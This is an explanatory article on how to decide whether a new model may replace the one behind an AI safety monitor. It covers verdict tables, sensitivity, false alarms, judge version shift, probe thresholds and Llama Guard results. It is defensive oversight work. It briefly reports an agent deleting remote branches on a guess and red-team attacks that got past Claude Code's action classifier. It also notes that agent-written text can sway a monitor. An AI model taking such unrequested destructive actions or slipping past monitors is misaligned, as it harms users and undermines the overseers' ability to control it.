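# Acceptance criteria for replacing the model behind an AI safety monitor

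## The decision and the four rules that could settle it

An AI safety monitor is a model that reads what another AI system receives, writes or does, then flags it if it looks dangerous and passes it otherwise. Some monitors are classifiers trained for this one job. Many others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) prompted with what to look for and how to answer. In both cases, the underlying model does not stay in service for long. When an operator swaps in a new model, someone has to decide whether the resulting monitor (the successor) may replace the one now in use (the incumbent).

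### What a monitor does and what a flag sets off

The simplest monitors score content. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model for text and images. According to OpenAI's guide, the model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as violence or self-harm. The developer decides how to respond, and might hide the text, send it to a person for review, take action against the account or just keep a log. The guide advises against blocking content automatically based on a score.

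When an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer, a monitor often decides whether each action can go ahead before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's machine. In its "auto mode", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a second model decides whether to approve those commands. This classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes. It does not see the agent's prose, because persuasive prose might lead it to a bad verdict. It should block actions like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent guessed which ones the user meant, then issued a command to delete them from the remote repository.

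When the classifier blocks a command, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, while a dangerous command that the classifier passes will run.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent must respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or stopping to ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review,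 which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

### Why operators replace the model

Monitor operators sometimes have no choice about replacing a model, because companies that rent out models over the internet also retire them, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, are retired along with the base model, so a custom-trained monitor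 is no safer from retirement than a prompted one. Both companies tell customers to test the replacement before they switch, but leave them to decide what result would be good enough.

Another reason to replace a monitor's model is that a better one is available. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their evaluations more powerful models are better at both detecting risk and working out what the user intended. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* gives accuracy as a reason for moving the service to a model built on GPT-4o, with the largest improvement in languages other than English. Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described its design, and Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. Users can set it back to 4.6, and where Sonnet 5 is unavailable the software uses another model, often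 the one running the session, so two people using the same product may well have different monitors.

A monitor that checks every risky action costs more to run as traffic grows, so an operator may also want a cheaper model to do the same job. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) lists the usual methods, quantisation and distillation, among the ordinary causes of model updates. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

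The last reason is hardly a decision, since the model can change while its name stays the same. The data company Databricks, which resells other firms' models, states in its *AI models maintenance policy* that from November 19, 2026 it redirects requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Databricks announced that change, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers often modify models without notice, for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. They inferred these changes from shifts in the models' output probabilities, and the two providers whose replies the paper describes would not discuss details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight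 models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights.

Monitors are as exposed to this as anything else. OpenAI's moderation guide says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. In practice, upgrades appear to be slower. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes a model from September 2024. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that an April 2026 code change in Codex replaced the reviewer's fixed model name, "gpt-5.4", with the label "codex-auto-review", which does not identify the underlying model.

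Once the old model is retired or silently changed, nobody can run it on new cases. An operator who wants to compare it with a successor needs a saved record of its verdicts and the cases it judged.

### The paired table

The comparison has to run both monitors on the same cases, because otherwise a difference in their results might come from the cases. Even on the same cases, a score can change because the judge is new. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Whether a new judge is harsher or milder can't be inferred just from its being newer, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026).

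Each test case also needs a reference label, dangerous or harmless, which the evaluation treats as the truth. The label and the two verdicts together give eight possible outcomes:

| | Successor flags | Successor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, incumbent flags | both catch it | lost catch |
| Dangerous, incumbent passes | gained catch | both miss it |
| Harmless, incumbent flags | false alarm from both | cleared alarm |
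| Harmless, incumbent passes | new alarm | both pass it |

A lost catch is a dangerous case that the incumbent flags and the successor passes. A gained catch is the reverse. Among harmless cases, a cleared alarm is one that only the incumbent flags, and a new alarm is one that only the successor flags. A loosened verdict is any case, dangerous or harmless, that the incumbent flags and the successor passes, so lost catches and cleared alarms are both loosened verdicts.

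Monitors sometimes return an error or an unreadable answer, and the table has no column for these cases. The natural choice is to score them by what the deployed system would do. For example, Claude Code denies an action when the server that should have reviewed it returns no verdict, so a missing verdict there counts as a flag.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment that fills in the dangerous half of such a table, with people in the incumbent's place. In it, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937. Both caught 137 and both missed 110, so replacing the testers with the classifier would gain 800 catches and lose 6. The experiment doesn't cover the harmless half of the table, so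 it gives no count of new alarms.

An improved version of a classifier can also miss attacks that the earlier version caught. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier one had caught.

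### Three rates

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anthropic's first published figures for the auto mode classifier were a sensitivity of 83% on real dangerous actions (reported as a 17% miss rate) and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, but it had only 52 dangerous actions for measuring sensitivity. There were so few because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it.

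Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Test sets usually have a much higher prevalence than live traffic because a representative sample would contain almost no dangerous cases. Sensitivity is measured only on dangerous cases and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones, so adding more harmless cases of the same kind changes neither. It does lower the share of flags that are correct. If 5% of 10,000 cases are dangerous, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate raises 640 flags, of which 450 are correct. If 0.1% are dangerous, it raises about 209 flags, of which 9 are correct.

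### A worked example

Suppose an operator has a test set of 10,000 labelled cases, of which 500 are dangerous (a prevalence of 5%) and 9,500 are harmless. The current model flags 450 of the dangerous cases and 190 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 450/500, or 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 190/9,500, or 2.00%. The operator could replace it with either of two successors. The numbers are invented and stay the same throughout.

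Successor A flags nothing that the incumbent did not flag already. It drops some of the incumbent's flags, 60 on dangerous cases and 40 on harmless ones:

| Successor A | Flags | Passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous, incumbent flags | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Dangerous, incumbent passes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless, incumbent flags | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Harmless, incumbent passes | 0 | 9,310 | 9,310 |

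Successor B changes more verdicts, and in every direction:

| Successor B | Flags | Passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous, incumbent flags | 445 | 5 | 450 |
| Dangerous, incumbent passes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Harmless, incumbent flags | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Harmless, incumbent passes | 160 | 9,150 | 9,310 |

Adding up the "Flags" column gives the rates. Successor A flags 390 of the 500 dangerous cases, a sensitivity of 78%, and 150 of the 9,500 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.58%. Successor B flags 445 + 35 = 480 dangerous cases, or 96%, and 90 + 160 = 250 harmless ones, or 2.63%.

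There is a shorter way to the differences, which uses only the cases where the two monitors disagree:

- change in sensitivity = (gained catches − lost catches) / dangerous cases
- change in false-alarm rate = (new alarms − cleared alarms) / harmless cases

For A, the first line gives (0 − 60)/500, a fall of 12 percentage points. For B, it gives (35 − 5)/500, a rise of 6 points. The 9,700 cases on which B and the incumbent agree do not affect either line. Balachandran, who traces the idea to a 1947 paper by the statistician Quinn McNemar, explains that where the old and new models agree, the true answer cannot affect the difference between them, so labeling those cases is wasted effort. Balachandran estimates that realistic updates leave between 80% and 99.9% of verdicts unchanged.

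### Four candidate rules

Should the operator install A, install B, or keep the incumbent for as long as the provider allows? Any of these rules could give an answer:

1. Highest raw agreement: choose the successor that gives the same verdict as the incumbent on the largest share of all cases.
2. No loosened dangerous verdict: reject any successor that passes something dangerous that the incumbent flagged.
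3. Lowest weighted cost: put a price on each missed danger and each false alarm, and choose the monitor with the smallest total.
4. Non-inferior detection: accept a successor if a statistical test shows that its sensitivity falls short of the incumbent's by less than a margin fixed in advance.

That margin is called the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from medicine, where some trials aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Balachandran's procedure for approving model updates is similar. Its "safe" verdict means that the new model's average loss exceeds the old one's by less than a stated tolerance, so the new model can still be slightly worse.

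Raw agreement and weighted cost rank the candidates, so they always produce a winner or a tie for first place. The ban on loosening and the non-inferiority test are pass-or-fail rules, and every candidate may fail. If that happens, an operator whose incumbent model retires in January needs another plan, such as sending more cases to people.

The ban on loosening is also ambiguous, because "dangerous verdict" can mean either any verdict of "dangerous" or a verdict on a case that really is dangerous. Under the first reading, the successor is disqualified if it fails to flag even one case that the incumbent flagged, including a false alarm. Under the second, it is disqualified only if it misses a dangerous case that the incumbent caught, and it can clear any number of false alarms.

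Only the second reading needs reference labels. To check the first, an operator can run both monitors on unlabelled traffic and count the cases that the incumbent flags but the successor passes. In the worked example, that count is 100 for Successor A and 105 for Successor B. With reference labels, the operator finds that 60 of A's cases and 5 of B's are lost catches.

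## What happens to verdicts when the judge model changes

Successors A and B are hypothetical, but several research groups have measured how verdicts change when a real judge model is replaced. Most of them studied models that judge quality, by scoring research proposals or picking the better of two answers, and only a few studied verdicts about danger. The quality studies are still useful because the best of them change only the judge and keep the cases and prompt fixed, much as an operator does when installing a successor.

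### Three upgrades, one set of proposals

The most careful of these studies is *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, by Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang. They used a fixed set of 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with human reviewers' soundness scores and lists of confirmed defects. Three pairs of models scored proposals from this set under the same instructions: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. All six have open weights, so Zhang and Yang could pin the exact weights and rule out silent changes. A constructed set of 48 proposals served as anchors, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The other 300 formed the pool.

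Zhang and Yang measured the change in standard deviations (SD), where 1 SD is the typical spread of scores between proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.31 SD on the anchors and 0.33 SD on the pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 SD on the anchors, but by only 0.11 SD on the pool, where the 95% confidence interval included zero. Testing on the anchors alone would have made Gemma 4 seem much stricter than it was on the pool.

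Mistral-Small 3.2 was also more lenient on average, but the larger problem was that it gave 93% of the pool the same score. The gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors shrank to 0.24 SD, from 0.73 SD with version 3.1. An operator who spot-checked its explanations would have found nothing wrong, because every reply had the right format and a specific justification for the score. When Zhang and Yang asked the model to list defects without giving a score, it found more of them in flawed proposals than in sound ones, which version 3.1 had not done. The new model could still read a proposal but could no longer turn what it read into a useful score.

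Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in Mistral-Small 3.2's scores and barely affected version 3.1. On 48 samples of code, the same upgrade made scores 0.79 SD more lenient but caused no collapse. The collapse therefore depended on a particular combination of model, prompt and task. Safety judges are sensitive to wording too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with twelve different prompts and found that the verdicts disagreed substantially. An operator who moves the incumbent's prompt to a new model is using a prompt that wasn't written for that model. Rewriting the prompt is reasonable, as long as the operator then tests the new prompt and the new model together.

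Giving a successor more background is not a reliable way to recover the incumbent's verdicts. Zhang and Yang tested whether the newer versions of Qwen and Gemma judged proposals differently because they knew more about the subject. They gave both versions of each model the same sheet of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero, and sheets of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

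A related test added a list of defects that belonged to a different proposal. This lowered the scores of sound proposals by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 and 0.30 points with Qwen 3.6. A judge's susceptibility to confident but irrelevant text can evidently change from one version to the next. This matters for a monitor because the agent it watches may have written the text.

### Origin, order and resolution

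Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a short formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z holds the judge's assessments of a case on separate criteria, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is a constant that raises or lowers every case's total by the same amount, and g converts that total into the judge's reported score. A new model can change b, w or g, and each change calls for a different response. Suppose a monitor scores danger from 1 to 10 and flags anything scored 6 or higher.

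If only b changes, every score shifts by the same amount. For example, if every case scores one point lower, a case that used to get 6 now gets 5 and passes. The cases keep their order, and lowering the cut-off to 5 restores the old verdicts. Zhang and Yang's remedy is calibration, which means working out a conversion between old and new scores.

If the new judge weighs kinds of harm differently, the order of the cases changes. It might give more weight to data leaks and less to deleted files, so that one leak rises from 5 to 7 while one deletion falls from 7 to 5. No cut-off on the new scores restores the old verdicts. A conversion table can't restore them either, because two cases with the same old score may have different new ones. The remedy is to rescore the old cases with the new judge or to keep the old judge.

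If g flattens out, the judge becomes less able to tell cases apart, as happened with Mistral-Small 3.2. When nearly every case gets a 5, any cut-off will flag either nearly everything or nearly nothing. Zhang and Yang advise against deploying such a judge.

The average score can stay nearly the same when a new judge model ranks cases differently. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the pool 0.80 SD lower, the middle third 0.20 SD higher and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher, so the shifts nearly cancel out. They also look like an improvement, since a good judge ought to separate weak proposals from strong ones. Of the six models, Gemma 4 ranked the proposals most like the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A successor may reorder the cases because it is better than the incumbent, but reference labels are needed to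 check this.

The reordering was large enough to affect real decisions. If a research team had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, upgrading Qwen would have replaced 37% of the selected proposals, upgrading Gemma 39% and upgrading Mistral 59%. Some of that turnover is noise, since a judge's selection also changes when it scores the same pool twice, but in each pair the new version added about 12 percentage points or more beyond that. Switching to another developer's model was at least as disruptive. Across twelve such pairings, the two judges disagreed about whether up to 59% of proposals met the acceptance cut-off.

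### An audit of about 200 calls

To tell these failures apart before a new judge scores anything important, Zhang and Yang propose an audit on anchors of known quality. It takes about 200 calls to the judge and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of all scores have the same value, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Do not deploy |
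| Has the order changed? | The two judges agree with each other on the order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The judges fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

The thresholds are conventional round numbers, and Zhang and Yang added them to the audit after seeing much of their data. They then tested the audit on two further pairs, with the thresholds for resolution and origin fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the anchors. It could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones, but the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of anchors, so the audit required calibration.

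Zhang and Yang next had both versions score 220 proposals from the pool. These scores confirmed the diagnosis, but the change was larger than the anchors had indicated, with a shift of 0.73 SD and 33% disagreement at the cut-off. Calibrating on the anchors reduced that disagreement only to 19%. In the other pair, DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash, and the audit again showed a need for calibration.

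This trial left out the question about order. Zhang and Yang measure agreement on order with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two runs put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 against each other, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 they scored against themselves, so the audit, taken literally, should have called for rescoring. The same is true of all three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a shift of origin. A check that flags nearly every upgrade is not much help in deciding which upgrades to accept.

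The check for lost resolution also needs adapting for a monitor with two verdicts. The incumbent in the worked example is working normally, but it passes 9,360 of its 10,000 cases, so far more than half of its verdicts are the same. Counting identical verdicts makes sense only on a set with roughly as many dangerous cases as harmless ones.

### Upgrades that leave accuracy where it was

Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrading a judge model makes it right more often. Each judge picked the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its picks with reference answers. One series of judges consisted of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other consisted of four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Each series included three upgrades, and the researchers tested each upgrade on three datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

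All 18 tests were McNemar tests, which use only the cases that exactly one of the two judges gets right. If the judges are equally good, those cases should split about evenly between them, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. In 18 tests, roughly one will fall below the usual 5% level by luck, so Yang and colleagues applied Holm's correction. The smallest of the 18 probabilities then has to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.3%, and the threshold rises step by step for the rest.

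Two results remained significant after the correction, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, this step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax tests was significant at the 5% level even before the correction, and no MiniMax step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On another dataset, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

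The MiniMax releases are not necessarily interchangeable. Two judges can be equally accurate but make errors on different cases. Small differences are also easy to miss in datasets of 419 to 1,997 comparisons. A 2-point fall in sensitivity would mean ten more missed dangers among the 500 in the worked example, and a test that finds no significant difference does not rule out a fall of that size.

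Resistance to distraction did improve fairly steadily. Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler and measured how often the filler swayed the judge. The rate was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

### How a judge goes stale

A judge can also get worse without any change to its own model if the systems it judges change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The questions came from a broad knowledge test and a set of hard maths problems, of which the older models solved 17% to 26% and the newer ones 42% to 50%.

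The researchers trained three base models as judges, using three methods for each. On the maths problems, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. At least some of this loss came from outdated training, because every judge did better on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points, when trained on newer answers instead. Stronger models making subtler mistakes could also explain part of the loss. The retrained judges lost little or no accuracy on the older models' answers, and some improved.

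*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar weakness in safety judges, which decide whether attacks on a model have succeeded. In this audit, which used 6,442 human-verified samples, judges validated on one model's outputs classified less well on other models' outputs. So if an operator has upgraded the agent since installing the incumbent monitor, they shouldn't require a replacement to match the incumbent's old sensitivity figure. They should test both monitors on the current agent's behavior.

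### From quality scores to danger verdicts

A monitor can very probably fail in the same ways. An LLM judge of danger is the same sort of model with a different prompt, and it can shift, reorder cases or lose resolution just as a judge of proposals can. But Mistral-Small 3.2 failed on research proposals and worked on code, so effect sizes measured on proposals shouldn't be expected to hold for shell commands. A shift of 0.3 SD changes verdicts only for cases near the cut-off, and the number of those cases depends on the traffic. A monitor also faces attackers who adapt to get past it, unlike a judge of research proposals.

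A small comparison in *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for testing whether models resist harmful requests, comes closer to what a monitor does. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labeled the same 190 turns from simulated attacks, using the same prompt, and chose different labels for 16.3% of them. In 14 turns, GPT-4o labeled the attacked model as fully complying and GPT-5.2 did not; the reverse never occurred. Overall, GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of turns as full compliance, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%.

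The developers chose GPT-5.2 partly because it was more conservative about declaring an attack successful. In a monitor that flags compliance, this would make it more lenient than GPT-4o. It would flag 9 of the 190 turns, compared with GPT-4o's 23, and all 14 changed verdicts would go from flagged to unflagged. Without reference labels, we can't tell how many of those 14 turns GPT-4o was right to flag.

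### When a threshold no longer fits

Many safety classifiers return a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to such a threshold when the underlying model changes. Their classifiers were probes, which score a prompt for harmfulness by taking a sum, with fixed weights, of a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. Shire and Kim trained each probe on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then swapped in the next version of the model without changing the probe or the threshold.

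A common way to check a classifier after an update is to compute its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every dangerous case scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

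AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how the classifier performs at the one in use. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two dangerous ones score 4 and 5, and the classifier flags anything from 4 up. AUROC is 1 and every verdict is correct. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, AUROC stays at 1, but the verdicts can change. Adding 2 makes the classifier flag two of the three harmless prompts, and subtracting 2 makes it miss both dangerous ones.

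Shire and Kim compared probes before and after updates to public models, making 18 comparisons across 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, the largest change in any of the 18. Under an earlier benchmark's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, and none of the 18 probes was stale by those criteria.

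In the worst case, the extra flags came with better detection, as sensitivity rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. A later update, from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, reduced sensitivity from 73.8% to 36.5%, though AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have considered this update an improvement.

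The rise to 15.12% is probably not typical of what an operator would see. Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of nine comparisons in which the original was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. In the other nine comparisons, where most updates went from one instruction-following model to another, only three changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two. The groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. A probe also depends on a model's internal activations, which the operator of a prompted LLM judge does not see. The closest everyday parallel to a probe is a moderation service that returns scores, such as OpenAI's.

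Shire and Kim also found a warning sign that is easy to check. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimates the new false-alarm rate from the change in the mean and spread of their scores, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this estimate detected 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on AUROC, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well. The operator can then reset the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, but harmless prompts can't show how many dangerous ones the classifier still catches.

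An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a large increase on one type of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms were 1.17 times as frequent on ordinary harmless prompts but 2.18 times as frequent on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones.

### Llama Guard, version by version

Developers sometimes publish their own comparison of two versions of a safety classifier. Meta's Llama Guard models read a prompt or a response, label it safe or unsafe, and name the category of harm. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3. Meta's model card, which appears on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, gives these results from the company's internal tests, with changes in percentage points from the matching Llama Guard 3 model:

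| Slice | Sensitivity | Change | False-alarm rate | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English text | 69% | +4 | 11% | −3 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | −2 | 3% | −1 |
| One image | 41% | +10 | 9% | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | +20 | 9% | −1 |

According to the card, Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds its predecessors' overall performance. The table supports this, but for a service whose users write in Hindi or Thai, sensitivity was already low and would fall slightly on average. The 20-point gain on prompts with several images is partly due to how the models were compared, because the older model accepts only one image and Meta showed it only the last.

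An outside test gives a much less even picture. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, collected more than 150 safety policies from companies, professional bodies and governments, and had language models write examples that break the rules and similar ones that do not. They then ran 19 safety classifiers on the results, including several generations of Llama Guard. The table shows each version's sensitivity in percent, with the 8-billion-parameter model standing for version 3:

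| Slice | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social media, messaging | 36.3 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| Social media, communities | 49.0 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| Social media, streaming | 42.8 | 51.6 | 57.7 |
| EU AI Act | 53.4 | 38.7 | 3.8 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 60.2 | 24.5 | 3.4 |
| Human resources, service companies | 38.6 | 17.7 | 23.7 |
| Human resources, customer-facing companies | 38.7 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
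| Finance | 82.8 | 49.0 | 60.6 |
| Law | 86.6 | 49.2 | 65.8 |
| Education | 31.4 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Code generation | 36.0 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

Between versions 2 and 3, sensitivity fell in nine of the twelve slices. Yet in Meta's own comparison, on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, version 3 improved on version 2, with much lower false-alarm rates. Fewer false alarms don't seem to explain the difference, because the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell in the same nine slices. A likelier explanation is that the two tests define danger differently. Meta used the hazard list it had trained the model to recognise, while Kang and colleagues used rules from many other organisations, including some rules that Meta's list barely covers. An operator with its own policy can't assume that an improvement reported by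 the developer will hold under that policy.

From version 3 to version 4, sensitivity rose in ten slices and fell to almost zero in the two on European law. The simple average over the twelve slices still rose, from 37.1% to 40.5%. An operator who screened for AI Act violations and switched to version 4 based on that average would have gone from catching 39% of them to catching 4%.

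## Choosing the test cases and deciding what counts as dangerous

Meta and *Poly-Guard* tested Llama Guard on different cases and with different definitions of danger. An operator building a test set also has to choose the cases and define danger, and a bad choice on either can determine in advance which monitor scores best.

### Where the dangerous cases come from

A random sample of the monitor's traffic is the fairest source of test cases. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which is about LLM judges that grade successive versions of an agent, recommends drawing tasks uniformly at random and getting reference labels for both versions. But a random sample of a safety monitor's traffic contains almost no dangerous cases, and someone has to label all of it to find them. Operators therefore look for dangerous cases elsewhere, and the easiest source is the current model's record, since people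 have already reviewed many of its flags.

If the operator in the worked example takes the dangerous cases only from that record, the incumbent scores 100% by construction, because it flagged all of them. A successor can at best tie, since every disagreement with the incumbent on these cases counts as a miss.

A log of incidents has the opposite bias. The incumbent scores 0% on the dangerous cases that got past it and did damage, so a successor can't score lower on them. Attacks that testers developed against the incumbent have a similar bias, because testers tend to keep the ones that work.

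| Dangerous cases in the test set | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 500 | 90% | 78% | 96% |
| Only the 450 that the incumbent flagged | 100% | 86.7% | 98.9% |
| Only the 50 that the incumbent passed | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Successor B looks slightly worse than the incumbent when tested only on cases the incumbent flagged, although its true sensitivity is six points higher. Successor A looks just as good as the incumbent when tested only on cases the incumbent missed, although it catches 60 fewer dangerous cases overall.

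Mixing the two sources helps only if the proportions are right. With equal numbers of catches and misses, A would seem to lose 6.7 points instead of 12, and B would seem to gain 34 points instead of 6. To get the proportions right, the operator would need to know how many dangerous cases the incumbent misses, which is what the test was meant to measure.

The choice of harmless cases can also bias the comparison, this time against the incumbent. If they all come from the incumbent's false alarms, its false-alarm rate on them is 100% and B's is 47%, even though B raises more false alarms than the incumbent on the full set.

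### What checking only the flags can estimate

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a patient's test result affects whether anyone checks for the disease. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that screening trials generally follow up only positive results, because the definitive test is often invasive and costly and the risk after a negative result is low. Nobody then knows how many people with the disease tested negative, so the trial can't estimate either test's absolute sensitivity. It can still estimate relative sensitivity, which is the new test's sensitivity divided by the standard test's.

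The equivalent for monitors is to run both on all the cases and label only those that at least one flags. With Successor B, that means labeling 835 cases instead of 10,000. Of these, 485 are dangerous. The incumbent flagged 450 of the dangerous cases and B flagged 480, so the relative sensitivity is 480/450, or 1.067. The dangerous cases that both monitors missed don't affect this ratio, because each monitor's sensitivity is divided by the same total number of dangerous cases, which cancels out.

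Cases that both monitors miss do affect the absolute figures. Dividing by the 485 known cases gives a sensitivity of 92.8% for the incumbent and 99.0% for B. Both figures are too high because both monitors missed another 15 cases, which makes the true figures 90% and 96%. If both had missed another 500 cases instead, the true figures would be 45.7% and 48.7%. The ratio would still be 1.067, but B's advantage would be 3 points instead of 6.

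van de Ven and colleagues derive a formula for relative sensitivity that also shows what is missing from a test set made of the incumbent's flags. In the terms used here, where a monitor's catches are the dangerous cases it flags:

relative sensitivity = (share of the incumbent's catches that the successor flags) / (share of the successor's catches that the incumbent flags)

For B this is (445/450) / (445/480), or 0.989/0.927, which is again 1.067. Testing only on the incumbent's flags measures the numerator and in effect assumes that the denominator is 1. That assumption is true for Successor A, which flags nothing new, and the operator can check this without labels. But once a successor raises new flags, someone has to label those too.

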